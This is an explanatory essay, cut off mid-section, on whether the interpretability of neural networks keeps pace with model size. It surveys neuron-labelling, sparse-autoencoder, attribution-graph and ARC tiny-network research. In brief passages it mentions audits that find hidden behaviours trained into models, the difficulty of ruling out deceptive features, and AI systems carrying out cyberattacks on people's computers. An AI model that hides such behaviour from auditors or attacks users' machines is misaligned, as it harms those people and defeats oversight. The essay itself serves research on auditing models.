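In *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described the views of Olah, who led the early work on InceptionV1, including a sketch of how legible models might be as they become stronger. In this sketch, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to form the right concepts and form muddled ones instead. As models approach human ability, their concepts become crisp and familiar. Beyond that point, models become less legible again as they form increasingly alien concepts that people have no words for.

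Olah's sketch was a conjecture. It had no units, and its horizontal axis was a model's strength, which depends on design and training as well as size. A curve that falls, rises and falls again is also hard to refute, because some stretch of it will match whatever trend a researcher finds across a handful of models.

In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether neurons are easier to read in larger models. They sampled 767 units from nine image models that differed in size, design and amount of training data. (A unit is a neuron, or a set of identical neurons that respond to different parts of the image.) For each unit, participants saw some images that activated it strongly and others that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would give a score of about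 50%, so a higher score means that the unit responds to something people can recognise.

The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers and found no benefit from larger models or larger training sets. No model was easier to read than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the oldest of the nine, and the latest models seemed somewhat worse. In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the test and ran it on more than 70 million units from 835 image models. Units tended to be harder to read in models that classified images more accurately.

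These results count against the rising stretch of Olah's curve, at least for vision. But they cannot isolate the effect of size, because the newer models also had different designs. The nine models from 2023 were tiny by current standards, with at most roughly 100 million parameters.

### A network retrained at many sizes

Cammarata distinguished the effects of a network's size from those of its design in the October 2026 essay that started the current dispute. The last layer of InceptionV1 had long seemed hopeless because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Many researchers attributed this to superposition, but Cammarata now blames flaws in the network's design, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made those layers look even less coherent than they were.

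Engineers have since found better ways to help deep layers learn, though they weren't trying to make neurons easier to interpret. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with these improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The neurons of small networks covered broader concepts, rather than combining unrelated ones as the superposition hypothesis suggests a network with too few neurons would. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one had separate neurons for many specific kinds.

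If Cammarata is right, a larger network needs more labels, but each label is as easy to write as in a smaller one. The result also fits poorly with the early dip in Olah's curve, where limited capacity was supposed to produce muddled concepts. Cammarata's comparison is better controlled than the 2023 study's because only the network's size changed, not its design, but the 2023 study had outside judges and a numerical score. Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis, although anyone can browse the retrained network and check.

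The essay also reinterprets some famous polysemantic neurons. Cammarata now thinks that the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share, according to a news digest's summary of MIT Technology Review's 19 October article on the debate (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, had looked for such a resemblance in 2020 and found none. People can usually find some resemblance between two things if they look long enough, so the new explanation needs a test it could fail. If it is correct, the neuron should fire for a V shape in a picture that contains neither cats nor cars.

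### From image models to language models

Most modern language models use a more complicated neuron than the one in InceptionV1. It computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

activation = gate(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*).

Here *x* is the list of inputs, and *g* and *u* are two lists of weights. The gate function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The second sum can be negative, so the activation can be too. Strong negative activations may mean something quite different from strong positive ones, so Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls them poles.

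In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, though many also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% have two related jobs, and roughly 2–4% remain unexplained. Results were similar in much larger models, such as Kimi K3.

Researchers had reached much more pessimistic conclusions in 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The tools and the definition of success have changed since then along with the models, so the contrast cannot show that larger models have neurons that are easier to interpret.

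Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity to neurons branching out as they learn. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and eventually also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was small, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

The number of neurons that have one job depends on how closely one looks at their weaker activations. A neuron in Qwen3-32B fires strongly for the *Titanic*, but when it fires weakly, the text may be about other voyages, or about steam engines and other technology of the period. One auditor could count this as a single job and another as three. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises readers to treat the 90% as a rough indication. In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

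A loose definition does little harm if the aim is to show that neurons are not hopelessly tangled. It is a bigger problem for comparing models of different sizes, because a small change in the threshold could create or hide a trend. Even a small unexplained share can also be a large number of poles. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000.

### Silencing, describing and simulating neurons

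The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, published in November 2026, provides more systematic evidence from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Many of the neurons in this mixture-of-experts model are grouped into "experts". For each token, a component called the router activates only a few of these, along with a shared expert that is active for every token.

The researchers first asked how many of these neurons matter at any moment. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

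Loss falls slowly as models grow. At the rate Michaud and colleagues found for the Pythia models, a 2.9% rise in loss is roughly what we would expect from using a model with 30% fewer parameters. So the weak activations contribute something, though much less than their number suggests.

Tigges and colleagues then studied what neurons do when they fire strongly. They traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output. They sorted each neuron's firings into modes, one for each role the neuron plays in the computation. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare tornado mode, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Safety researchers have reason to worry about rare modes, because the label "Colorado" would be right nearly every time but would leave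 out the tornado mode.

AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons after running experiments on them, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and it was 95% accurate when the comparison was random text. That is an easy comparison, since a random passage seldom has anything to do with a neuron's subject, such as Colorado. The 95% figure can also be misleading about how well the descriptions would work in practice. Suppose that a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and that the second model is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It will flag about 51 of every 1,000 passages, and about 50 of those will be false alarms.

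Simulation is a harder test, in which a model reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. Researchers then switch the neuron off, which damages the subject model's predictions, and see how much of the damage they can repair by inserting the predicted activations. For strong activations, the descriptions recovered 73% of the repairable damage. The test measures the neuron's effect on the model, so a description can't score well just by naming the right topic.

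Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. This is impressive because the descriptions had to work beyond the examples the agents based them on. But they didn't have to be complete. An agent could presumably write a passage full of Colorado place names without knowing anything about the tornado mode.

All these results are best for extreme activations. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range, and the descriptions predicted those activations best. Tigges and colleagues regard this as good news, because the activations that are easiest to describe also have the most influence on the model. Weaker activations remain harder to describe, and a model ten times larger may have many more of them.

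### What a neuron contributes

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still have a single effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) therefore examines each neuron's contribution to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, fires for text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by the inputs that make it fire, and an automated description of those inputs doesn't mention the name.

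In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is stronger evidence against arbitrary mixing than a list of the inputs that activate a neuron, because it concerns what the rest of the network receives. But it doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, since a neuron could contribute one concept in one passage and an unrelated one in another, most obviously when its activation changes sign.

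Shone and Dunlap also answer an older objection to studying neurons. Researchers had worried that a network represents concepts in a different code at each layer, so that a reader would have to learn a new code each time. But when Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. If that holds in deeper networks, researchers would have more neurons to read but wouldn't have to learn new codes for the extra layers.

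The other objection is that a network spreads each fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found this largely true, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person can still read how the model recalls it, though this takes more work than finding a single neuron that stores the fact.

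Other recent work finds that a neuron can respond to more than one concept, but that the concepts can be separated. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even the neurons most closely tied to one concept consistently responded to others. However, the strength of the response fell in a distinct range for each concept, with little overlap. For example, such a neuron might fire at around 2 for rivers and around 5 for banks. A description that covered only its strongest activations would correctly identify banks but leave out rivers.

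Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) separate the concepts using only a model's weights, without running it on any text. They noticed that a neuron with one coherent meaning strongly affects a few words in the vocabulary and has little effect on the rest. Their method searches a neuron's weights for directions with this property, dividing the neuron into several interpretable "vocabulary channels". They applied it to models with about two billion and eight billion parameters.

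If neurons are bundles of readable channels, researchers can still study them, but they have to describe each channel rather than each neuron. A model with 100,000 neurons and five channels in each would have 500,000 channels to describe. If the number of channels per neuron also rises as models grow, the work will grow faster than the number of neurons.

### Neurons needed per token in 23 models

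Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model, so their result cannot show a trend. A much older comparison, by Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis in 2023, covered OPT language models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and gave mixed results. Larger models had more neurons that detect a particular token, which are easy to label, and more "dead" neurons, which never fired on a large and varied collection of text. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. But the neurons that track a token's position in the text did so less explicitly in the larger models.

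In late November 2026, inneratom-ai ran the newer sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The test measured how many neurons a model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues.

The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families of dense models, while the number rose. To compare the families, we can assume that the number follows a power law:

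neurons needed per token ∝ parameters^*b*.

An exponent *b* of 1 would mean that the number of neurons needed grows in proportion to the model, and 0 would mean that it doesn't grow at all. For each family,

*b* = log(rise in neurons needed) / log(rise in parameters).

The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest and needs 20.5 times as many neurons, so *b* is log 20.5 / log 100, or about 0.66. The last two columns of the table come from this formula, and the others come from inneratom-ai.

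| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Exponent *b* | Rise for each tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 0.66 | 4.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 0.57 | 3.7-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 0.43 | 2.7-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 0.24 | 1.7-fold |

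Every exponent lies between 0 and 1, so the number of neurons needed grows with model size, but more slowly than the model does. Larger models therefore use a smaller share of their neurons at a time, which those who think neurons are clean can cite in their favor. Those who disagree can point out that the number still grows, reaching 286,000 in the largest Gemma model.

The slow growth is less encouraging than it looks, because it comes mostly from larger models having more parameters per neuron. The largest Gemma model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 36 times as many neurons. It also uses its neurons more selectively, but the share needed on each token fell by less than half, which brings the growth in neurons needed down from 36 times to about 20. A neuron in a wider network has more inputs and outputs, so tracing its connections may take longer.

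Studying the connections between neurons could make the total work grow faster than the model. The number of pairs among a set of neurons rises roughly with the square of their number, so *b* doubles for pairs. It is then about 1.3 in Gemma 3 and 1.1 in Qwen3, though still below 1 in OLMo and Granite. On a typical token, the smallest Gemma model has about 100 million pairs of needed neurons and the largest about 41 billion. The neurons in most pairs probably have little effect on each other. inneratom-ai credits Transluce, an AI research organisation, with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and still reflect what the model does. If such circuits stay small in large models, explaining any one behaviour takes far less work than the count of neurons needed per token suggests.

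The exponents are rough because each depends only on the smallest and largest model in a family, and the Granite models differ in size by a factor of just four. Families also differ for reasons other than size. The Granite model with two billion parameters needs 121,000 neurons, more than the 105,000 that OLMo needs with seven billion. Extrapolating to a dense model with a trillion parameters gives about three million neurons per token at Gemma's rate and about half a million at Granite's.

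The 2.9% budget may also be harder for large models to meet. They start with a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute error. This stricter requirement could explain some of the increase in neurons.

Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts of the model they studied, but left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert too, it found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, so the original figure made the model look sparser than it is. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the number needed, but the model still needed 12% of them to stay within the budget.

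The router can make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only verbs to one expert, every neuron there will appear to specialise in verbs, even if it would respond just as strongly to nouns. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with a standard algorithm that groups similar tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model.

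For predicting the model's behavior, it matters less whether the router or the neuron does the sorting, because in normal use the neuron never receives the other tokens. The difference matters more for explaining the mechanism, since the explanation has to include the router if the router does the sorting.

### What the critics dispute

Several prominent researchers rejected the broader conclusions drawn from Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. The first complaint is now weaker, because Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, published their experiments a few weeks later. The second is harder to answer, because labels alone do not explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons produce a single answer.

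*Media Monitor* also reports the reaction of Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies mathematical approaches to explaining networks. Hilton estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right. Cammarata counts neurons whose main function people can recognise. Someone who counts the interactions among neurons, or requires an explanation precise enough to rule out unexpected behaviour, could reasonably arrive at a tiny fraction. Neither figure measures how understanding changes with model size.

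Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability. Cammarata also concedes that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. If important concepts exist only in combinations, someone reading neurons one at a time could miss them even if every neuron were perfectly legible.

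Legible neurons are already somewhat useful, though they don't replace other tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by what makes them fire and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original version of a model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into it. This comparison avoids much of the work that a larger model would otherwise add, because the auditor can concentrate on what has changed.

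All of this research used models whose weights are public. testingthewaters regrets that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the techniques work on models with secret designs, but expects at least some of the work to carry over. The uncertainty is greatest for the last part of Olah's curve, where models form concepts that people lack. A neuron for such a concept might be among the few per cent that nobody understands. It might also receive a familiar label that fits its strongest activations but not the rest, and an audit would then count it as clean.

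The most direct way to test the effect of size would be to describe and score neurons from several models in one family in the same way, much as Zimmermann and colleagues did with human judges and image models. For language models, inneratom-ai has compared how many neurons are needed, but not how well anyone can describe them. Its next study is meant to check Cammarata's 90% estimate by labelling neurons.

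## How much of a model's behaviour has been explained

Labelling every neuron in a model would not show how much of its behaviour researchers can explain. They have tried to measure this for single attention heads, whole layers and entire tiny networks, but the same result can look excellent or poor depending on the measure.

### Circuits in small and large models

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most direct test of circuit research on a large model. They studied Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, far more than the models in earlier circuit studies had. The work took months and covered one narrow skill, which was how Chinchilla finds the letter for the right answer to a multiple-choice question when it already has that answer.

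The standard tools worked on a model of this size. One of them, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. The researchers used such tools to trace the final step to a small set of attention heads and neuron layers. Some of the heads picked out the correct letter, apparently by representing an answer's place in the list, such as "third item". This account worked well for ordinary questions with the usual letters, but it explained only part of what the heads did when the labels were random letters.

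The researchers could locate the relevant parts of a very large model but could not fully say what those parts compute, even for a skill that amounts to looking up a letter. They studied only one model, so the result does not show that the model's size was the obstacle.

Explanations of single heads in much smaller models are incomplete too. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, discusses two well-known examples. The first, an induction head, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. The participants estimated that replacing such a head with a few lines of code that do exactly this would recover only 10–20% of the performance lost when the head always outputs its average value. The second, a head in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, makes the model less likely to repeat a word that has already appeared.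 That explanation recovered 77%, but only 30–40% when it also had to specify how the head selects the words it attends to.

Explaining small models would still save work on large ones if the same circuits reappeared in them. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tested this by tracking the circuits for a few simple tasks through training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Models of different sizes learned each task after training on about the same amount of text, and they often used the same algorithm, built from the same types of component. Individual attention heads sometimes stopped performing their function during training and others took it over, but the algorithm stayed the same. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

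A researcher who understands the algorithm in a small model therefore has a head start on a larger one, although they must find the components again and there may be more of them. This head start reduces the effect of size for abilities that both models share. It doesn't help with abilities that only large models have, and the study could only use tasks that were easy enough for small models. Chinchilla is 25 times larger than the largest model in the study.

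### Sparse autoencoders and the error they leave

A circuit study explains one behaviour, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to capture everything a layer represents. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each trained SAEs on a leading model of the time.

Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries on GPT-4. Instead of penalising the sum of the entries, they kept a fixed number of the strongest entries on each token and set the rest to zero. Their measure of error is 1 if the SAE does no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 0 if it reproduces the activations perfectly. The lowest error they could reach with a given amount of computing power followed a smooth curve:

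error = 0.09 + 0.056 × *C*^(−0.084).

Here *C* is the computing power used to train the SAE, as a fraction of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The formula gives an error of about 24% when *C* is one hundred-thousandth. If the curve continued far beyond the range that Gao and colleagues tested, training the SAE with as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-4 would still leave an error of about 15%, and no amount of computing power would bring the error below 9%.

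Adding computing power brings clearly diminishing returns here. Halving the part of the error that computing power can remove takes about 3,800 times as much computing power. Letting more entries be active also reduces the error, but gives researchers more to read for every token.

The part of a model that SAEs leave unexplained can include facts the model knows. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 12 million features in the largest SAE ever fired. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

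Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how common it was. A dictionary with *n* entries that fire was more likely than not to include a concept that made up at least about one part in *n* of the training data. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one part in 12 million. By this rule, capturing concepts ten times rarer takes about ten times as many entries that fire. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had.

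Rare features don't account for all of the error. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of it from the original activations. The other half seemed to differ in kind, with fewer features that the SAE had yet to learn, and some of it may be a by-product of how the SAE rewrites activations. This half still damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest. Larger SAEs also mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. A larger SAE should pick up more of the missing features, but it may do little about the rest of the error.

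Errors are also hard to compare across models of different sizes. A common score is

*R*² = 1 − (squared error / variance of the activations).

Suppose the activations of a small model have a variance of 100 and its SAE has a squared error of 20, so *R*² is 80%. If a larger model has a variance of 1,000 and a squared error of 100, *R*² rises to 90% although the error is five times as large. If the extra variance has little influence on the model's output, the higher *R*² may accompany a worse explanation. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) reports this pattern in the middle layers of language models. With the number of active entries held fixed, *R*² improved with model size while the SAEs preserved the models' behaviour less well. The post presents this as a warning about *R*², not as evidence of a hard limit on interpretability.

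### What a small rise in loss can hide

A more meaningful test is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them and measure how well the model still predicts text. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports that GPT-4 with the 16-million-entry SAE inserted did only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq guessed that most other SAEs did worse, leaving the equivalent of between 1% and 10% of the original computing power, or even less. These figures are for an SAE at a single layer. Tracing a circuit across layers requires several SAEs, which together make the model's predictions worse still.

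Yet researchers have often reported that SAEs recover more than 90% of a model's performance. Both descriptions can be accurate. The usual calculation of the explained share is

explained share = 1 − (loss with the SAE − original loss) / (loss with the activations deleted − original loss).

Deleting all the activations at one point in a model raises its loss enormously, so the denominator is very large and almost any SAE gets a high score. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, deleting the activations raises this to 13, and training the model with a tenth of the computing power would make its loss 12% higher. The table shows what different results would mean for this invented model.

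| Loss with the SAE | Explained share | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 2.10 | 99.1% | 37% |
| 2.24 | 97.8% | 10% |
| 3.00 | 90.9% | 0.03% |

In this case, explaining 98% of a model's performance corresponds to losing nine-tenths of the computing power. Much of a model's performance comes from grammar and common phrases, which even weak models learn. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* points out that GPT-2 Small gets most of the way from a broken model to GPT-4 on this kind of scale. An explanation could therefore score very well without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-2. The same participant roughly estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would only match GPT-3.5, and that a large model needs about 99%.

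The measure also becomes more lenient as models improve. In the invented example, an explained share of 99% corresponds to losing about two-thirds of the model's computing power. For a weaker model with an original loss of 3, the same 99% would correspond to losing only about half. If the field reported the same explained share for each new and better model, the share of computing power lost would therefore be growing.

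Another participant in the dialogue doubted that an explanation has to reach 99% to be useful. GPT-4 may be better than GPT-3.5 mainly because it gets a few crucial things right, and an explanation of those could be valuable even if it missed much else. Some of the measured damage may also come from the substitution itself, because the parts of a model are adjusted to one another and replacing one can disturb the others even when the explanation is good. But the participant accepted that ruling out a deceptive feature by listing all of a model's features would take about 99.9%.

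An experiment by Chen, Engels and Tegmark gives some support to the idea that substitution causes part of the damage. They left the SAE unchanged and retrained the model slightly to work with it. This removed 30–55% of the performance loss, according to a summary by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, so some of the damage could evidently be repaired without a better SAE. But 45–70% of the loss remained, and the retrained model is no longer quite the one the researchers set out to explain.

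### Attribution graphs

SAEs show which features a model represents at one point in its computation, but not how one feature leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace the steps from a prompt to the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

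The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a newer kind of dictionary that imitates what neurons compute instead of only rewriting their activations. It had 30 million features across all layers, and each could influence any later layer. For each prompt, they ran the transcoder alongside the original model and added "error nodes" to make up the difference. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output, and removed the features and connections that contributed little. Finally, a person labelled the remaining features and grouped those with similar roles.

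For one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the graph against the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the swap would not be expected to produce California's capital if the model had only memorised the answer.

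The graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even for those prompts, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They take the attention patterns from the original model, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to those positions. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, which can represent a large part of the computation. In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues tested the substitute without error nodes on a smaller, 18-layer model, and it chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

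A trained person could often spot the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, though checking it took longer. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each successful explanation takes about six hours, including the failures. Ten people working 1,500 hours a year each would therefore explain about 2,500 prompts a year, and a popular chatbot answers far more than that every minute. Most of the prompts studied were also short, and each graph covers only one step of the output.

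Lindsey and colleagues found a sign that larger models can be simpler in some respects. Features that work the same way in several languages were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, and Haiku reused its addition features in contexts that had little to do with arithmetic. Someone who understands a shared feature can recognise it in many places. But the researchers' most consistent finding was that the computation was complex, even for simple prompts. They warned that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only modest evidence of its safety.

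Since then, Anthropic has used the graphs mainly to investigate particular problems. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how researchers start from transcripts of worrying behaviour, look for important SAE features in them, and sometimes build a graph from there. The number of features makes this difficult, since even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or wording.

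One experiment reduced the number of features researchers have to read by averaging the activations over a whole conversation turn before training the SAE. When a chatbot gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the ordinary SAE mostly showed features for digits and arithmetic, while the averaged one showed a feature for wrong answers to such puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. However, the judge picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones, so averaging leaves out details that could matter.

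Lindsey reports that by December 2026 the team's work included finding the causes of real incidents, such as cyberattacks by AI systems on people's computers. A partial explanation may be enough for a single incident. Google DeepMind's team has also moved away from SAEs.

### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Even networks with a few hundred parameters can be hard to explain, which suggests that size is not the only obstacle. In early 2026 the Alignment Research Center published *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge. The models are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The Center had more or less fully explained one with 32 parameters, but had tried and failed to explain one with 432.

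Under one strict standard, an explanation of a network must let someone deduce an estimate of its accuracy from the weights, without running the network on examples. One test compares this estimate with one obtained by running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes. The deduced estimate should be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation.

A harder test, called surprise accounting, measures how much remains unexplained after an explanation is given. It adds up, in bits, the surprise of every check that could have turned out differently, where one bit is the surprise of correctly guessing a coin toss. It then adds any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. The explanation is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection used to train the network. This prevents a long list of observations from passing as understanding.

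The Center's three main examples all look for the second-largest number.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well the Center understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 lists | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided all possible inputs into six regions and found that the network follows a simple linear formula in each. Checking the weights and the six formulas came to about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the selection done by training. The number of regions grows exponentially in deeper networks, so this approach soon becomes useless. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to shorten the work.

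The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons. Five of them form a fairly separate circuit that tracks the largest number seen so far, and what the largest would be if one of the numbers were left out. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number. If leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it has 22 neurons, and they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to it. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are densely connected, and small inaccuracies in the explanation grow as it is extended to more complicated neurons. The researchers therefore did not fully explain the algorithm that the trained network uses.

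The step from 32 to 432 parameters suggests that the effort needed for a complete explanation rises steeply with size, although three networks are too few to show a trend. Chinchilla is about 160 million times larger than the network that the Center could not fully explain. Tiny networks could also be unusually hard to explain for their size, because training has to fit a whole algorithm into a few neurons, while a large network has room to keep its parts separate. The Center replies that language models can easily do the same tasks, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely should be able to explain these networks first.

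AI systems have not clearly changed the situation. Volunteers worked out more of how the 432-parameter network operates, but describing what its neurons do is not the same as deducing its accuracy. In the summer of 2026, when the Center's researchers were already using a lot of AI assistance, Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be "a huge milestone".

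A commenter replied with an AI-written summary of private code that supposedly explains the 432-parameter network. According to the summary, the accuracy calculated from the weights is 0.953019, exactly the same as the result of random sampling. This match is suspicious because sampling would typically be off by about 0.0002 even with a million random inputs, so an independent calculation should not agree with it to six decimal places. The code may have sorted the errors in one sample into categories, which would add up to the right total without predicting it. Outsiders cannot check this while the code is private.

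The Center has made more progress with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method for estimating the average output of a simple layered network with random weights, without running it. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling. It works better as width increases, because random effects average out across many neurons, but it breaks down as depth grows. Hilton compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which he expects to be much harder.

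Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites anyone to improve the Center's method and allows entries written by AI. The best entries in the warm-up round, which used networks with eight hidden layers, seem to have been mostly variants of that method combined with small trained networks. Many contestants apparently had help from language models. AI can therefore contribute when a problem has a clear score, but the contest covers only random networks, which have no learned behaviour to explain.

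Christiano wants methods that can handle larger models by using more computing power, and is willing to abandon any whose computing needs grow faster than those of training. If such a method existed, explanations could keep up as models grow. It would have to find explanations automatically, much as training finds the networks themselves. He thinks this is less likely than not to be feasible, and gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

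## Does the record of older fields carry over to interpretability?

Researchers have explained only a small part of what large models do. That alone doesn't mean they will fall further behind, since a young field may speed up. The record of older fields suggests a more pessimistic argument:

1. In mature fields, each researcher achieves less progress than before.
2. Interpretability shares the causes of that decline.
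3. Effort on interpretability will not grow fast enough to compensate.
4. Understanding will therefore fall further behind what models can do.

The third premise is essential. In semiconductors, research productivity fell 18-fold and transistor counts still doubled on schedule, because the industry kept hiring.

The first premise holds for most of the fields that economists have examined. Chip makers, seed companies and drug companies all got less from each researcher or dollar over time. But the productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, and drug approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010. Fort and colleagues also found that American firms now obtain more patents per research dollar than they used to. These histories all come from long-established fields, because economists can't calculate a long-term trend for a young one. Interpretability is little more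 than a decade old, even by the count in Hendrycks and Hiscott's critical AI Frontiers essay, so it may not have reached the stage at which returns fall.

### Which causes of decline interpretability shares

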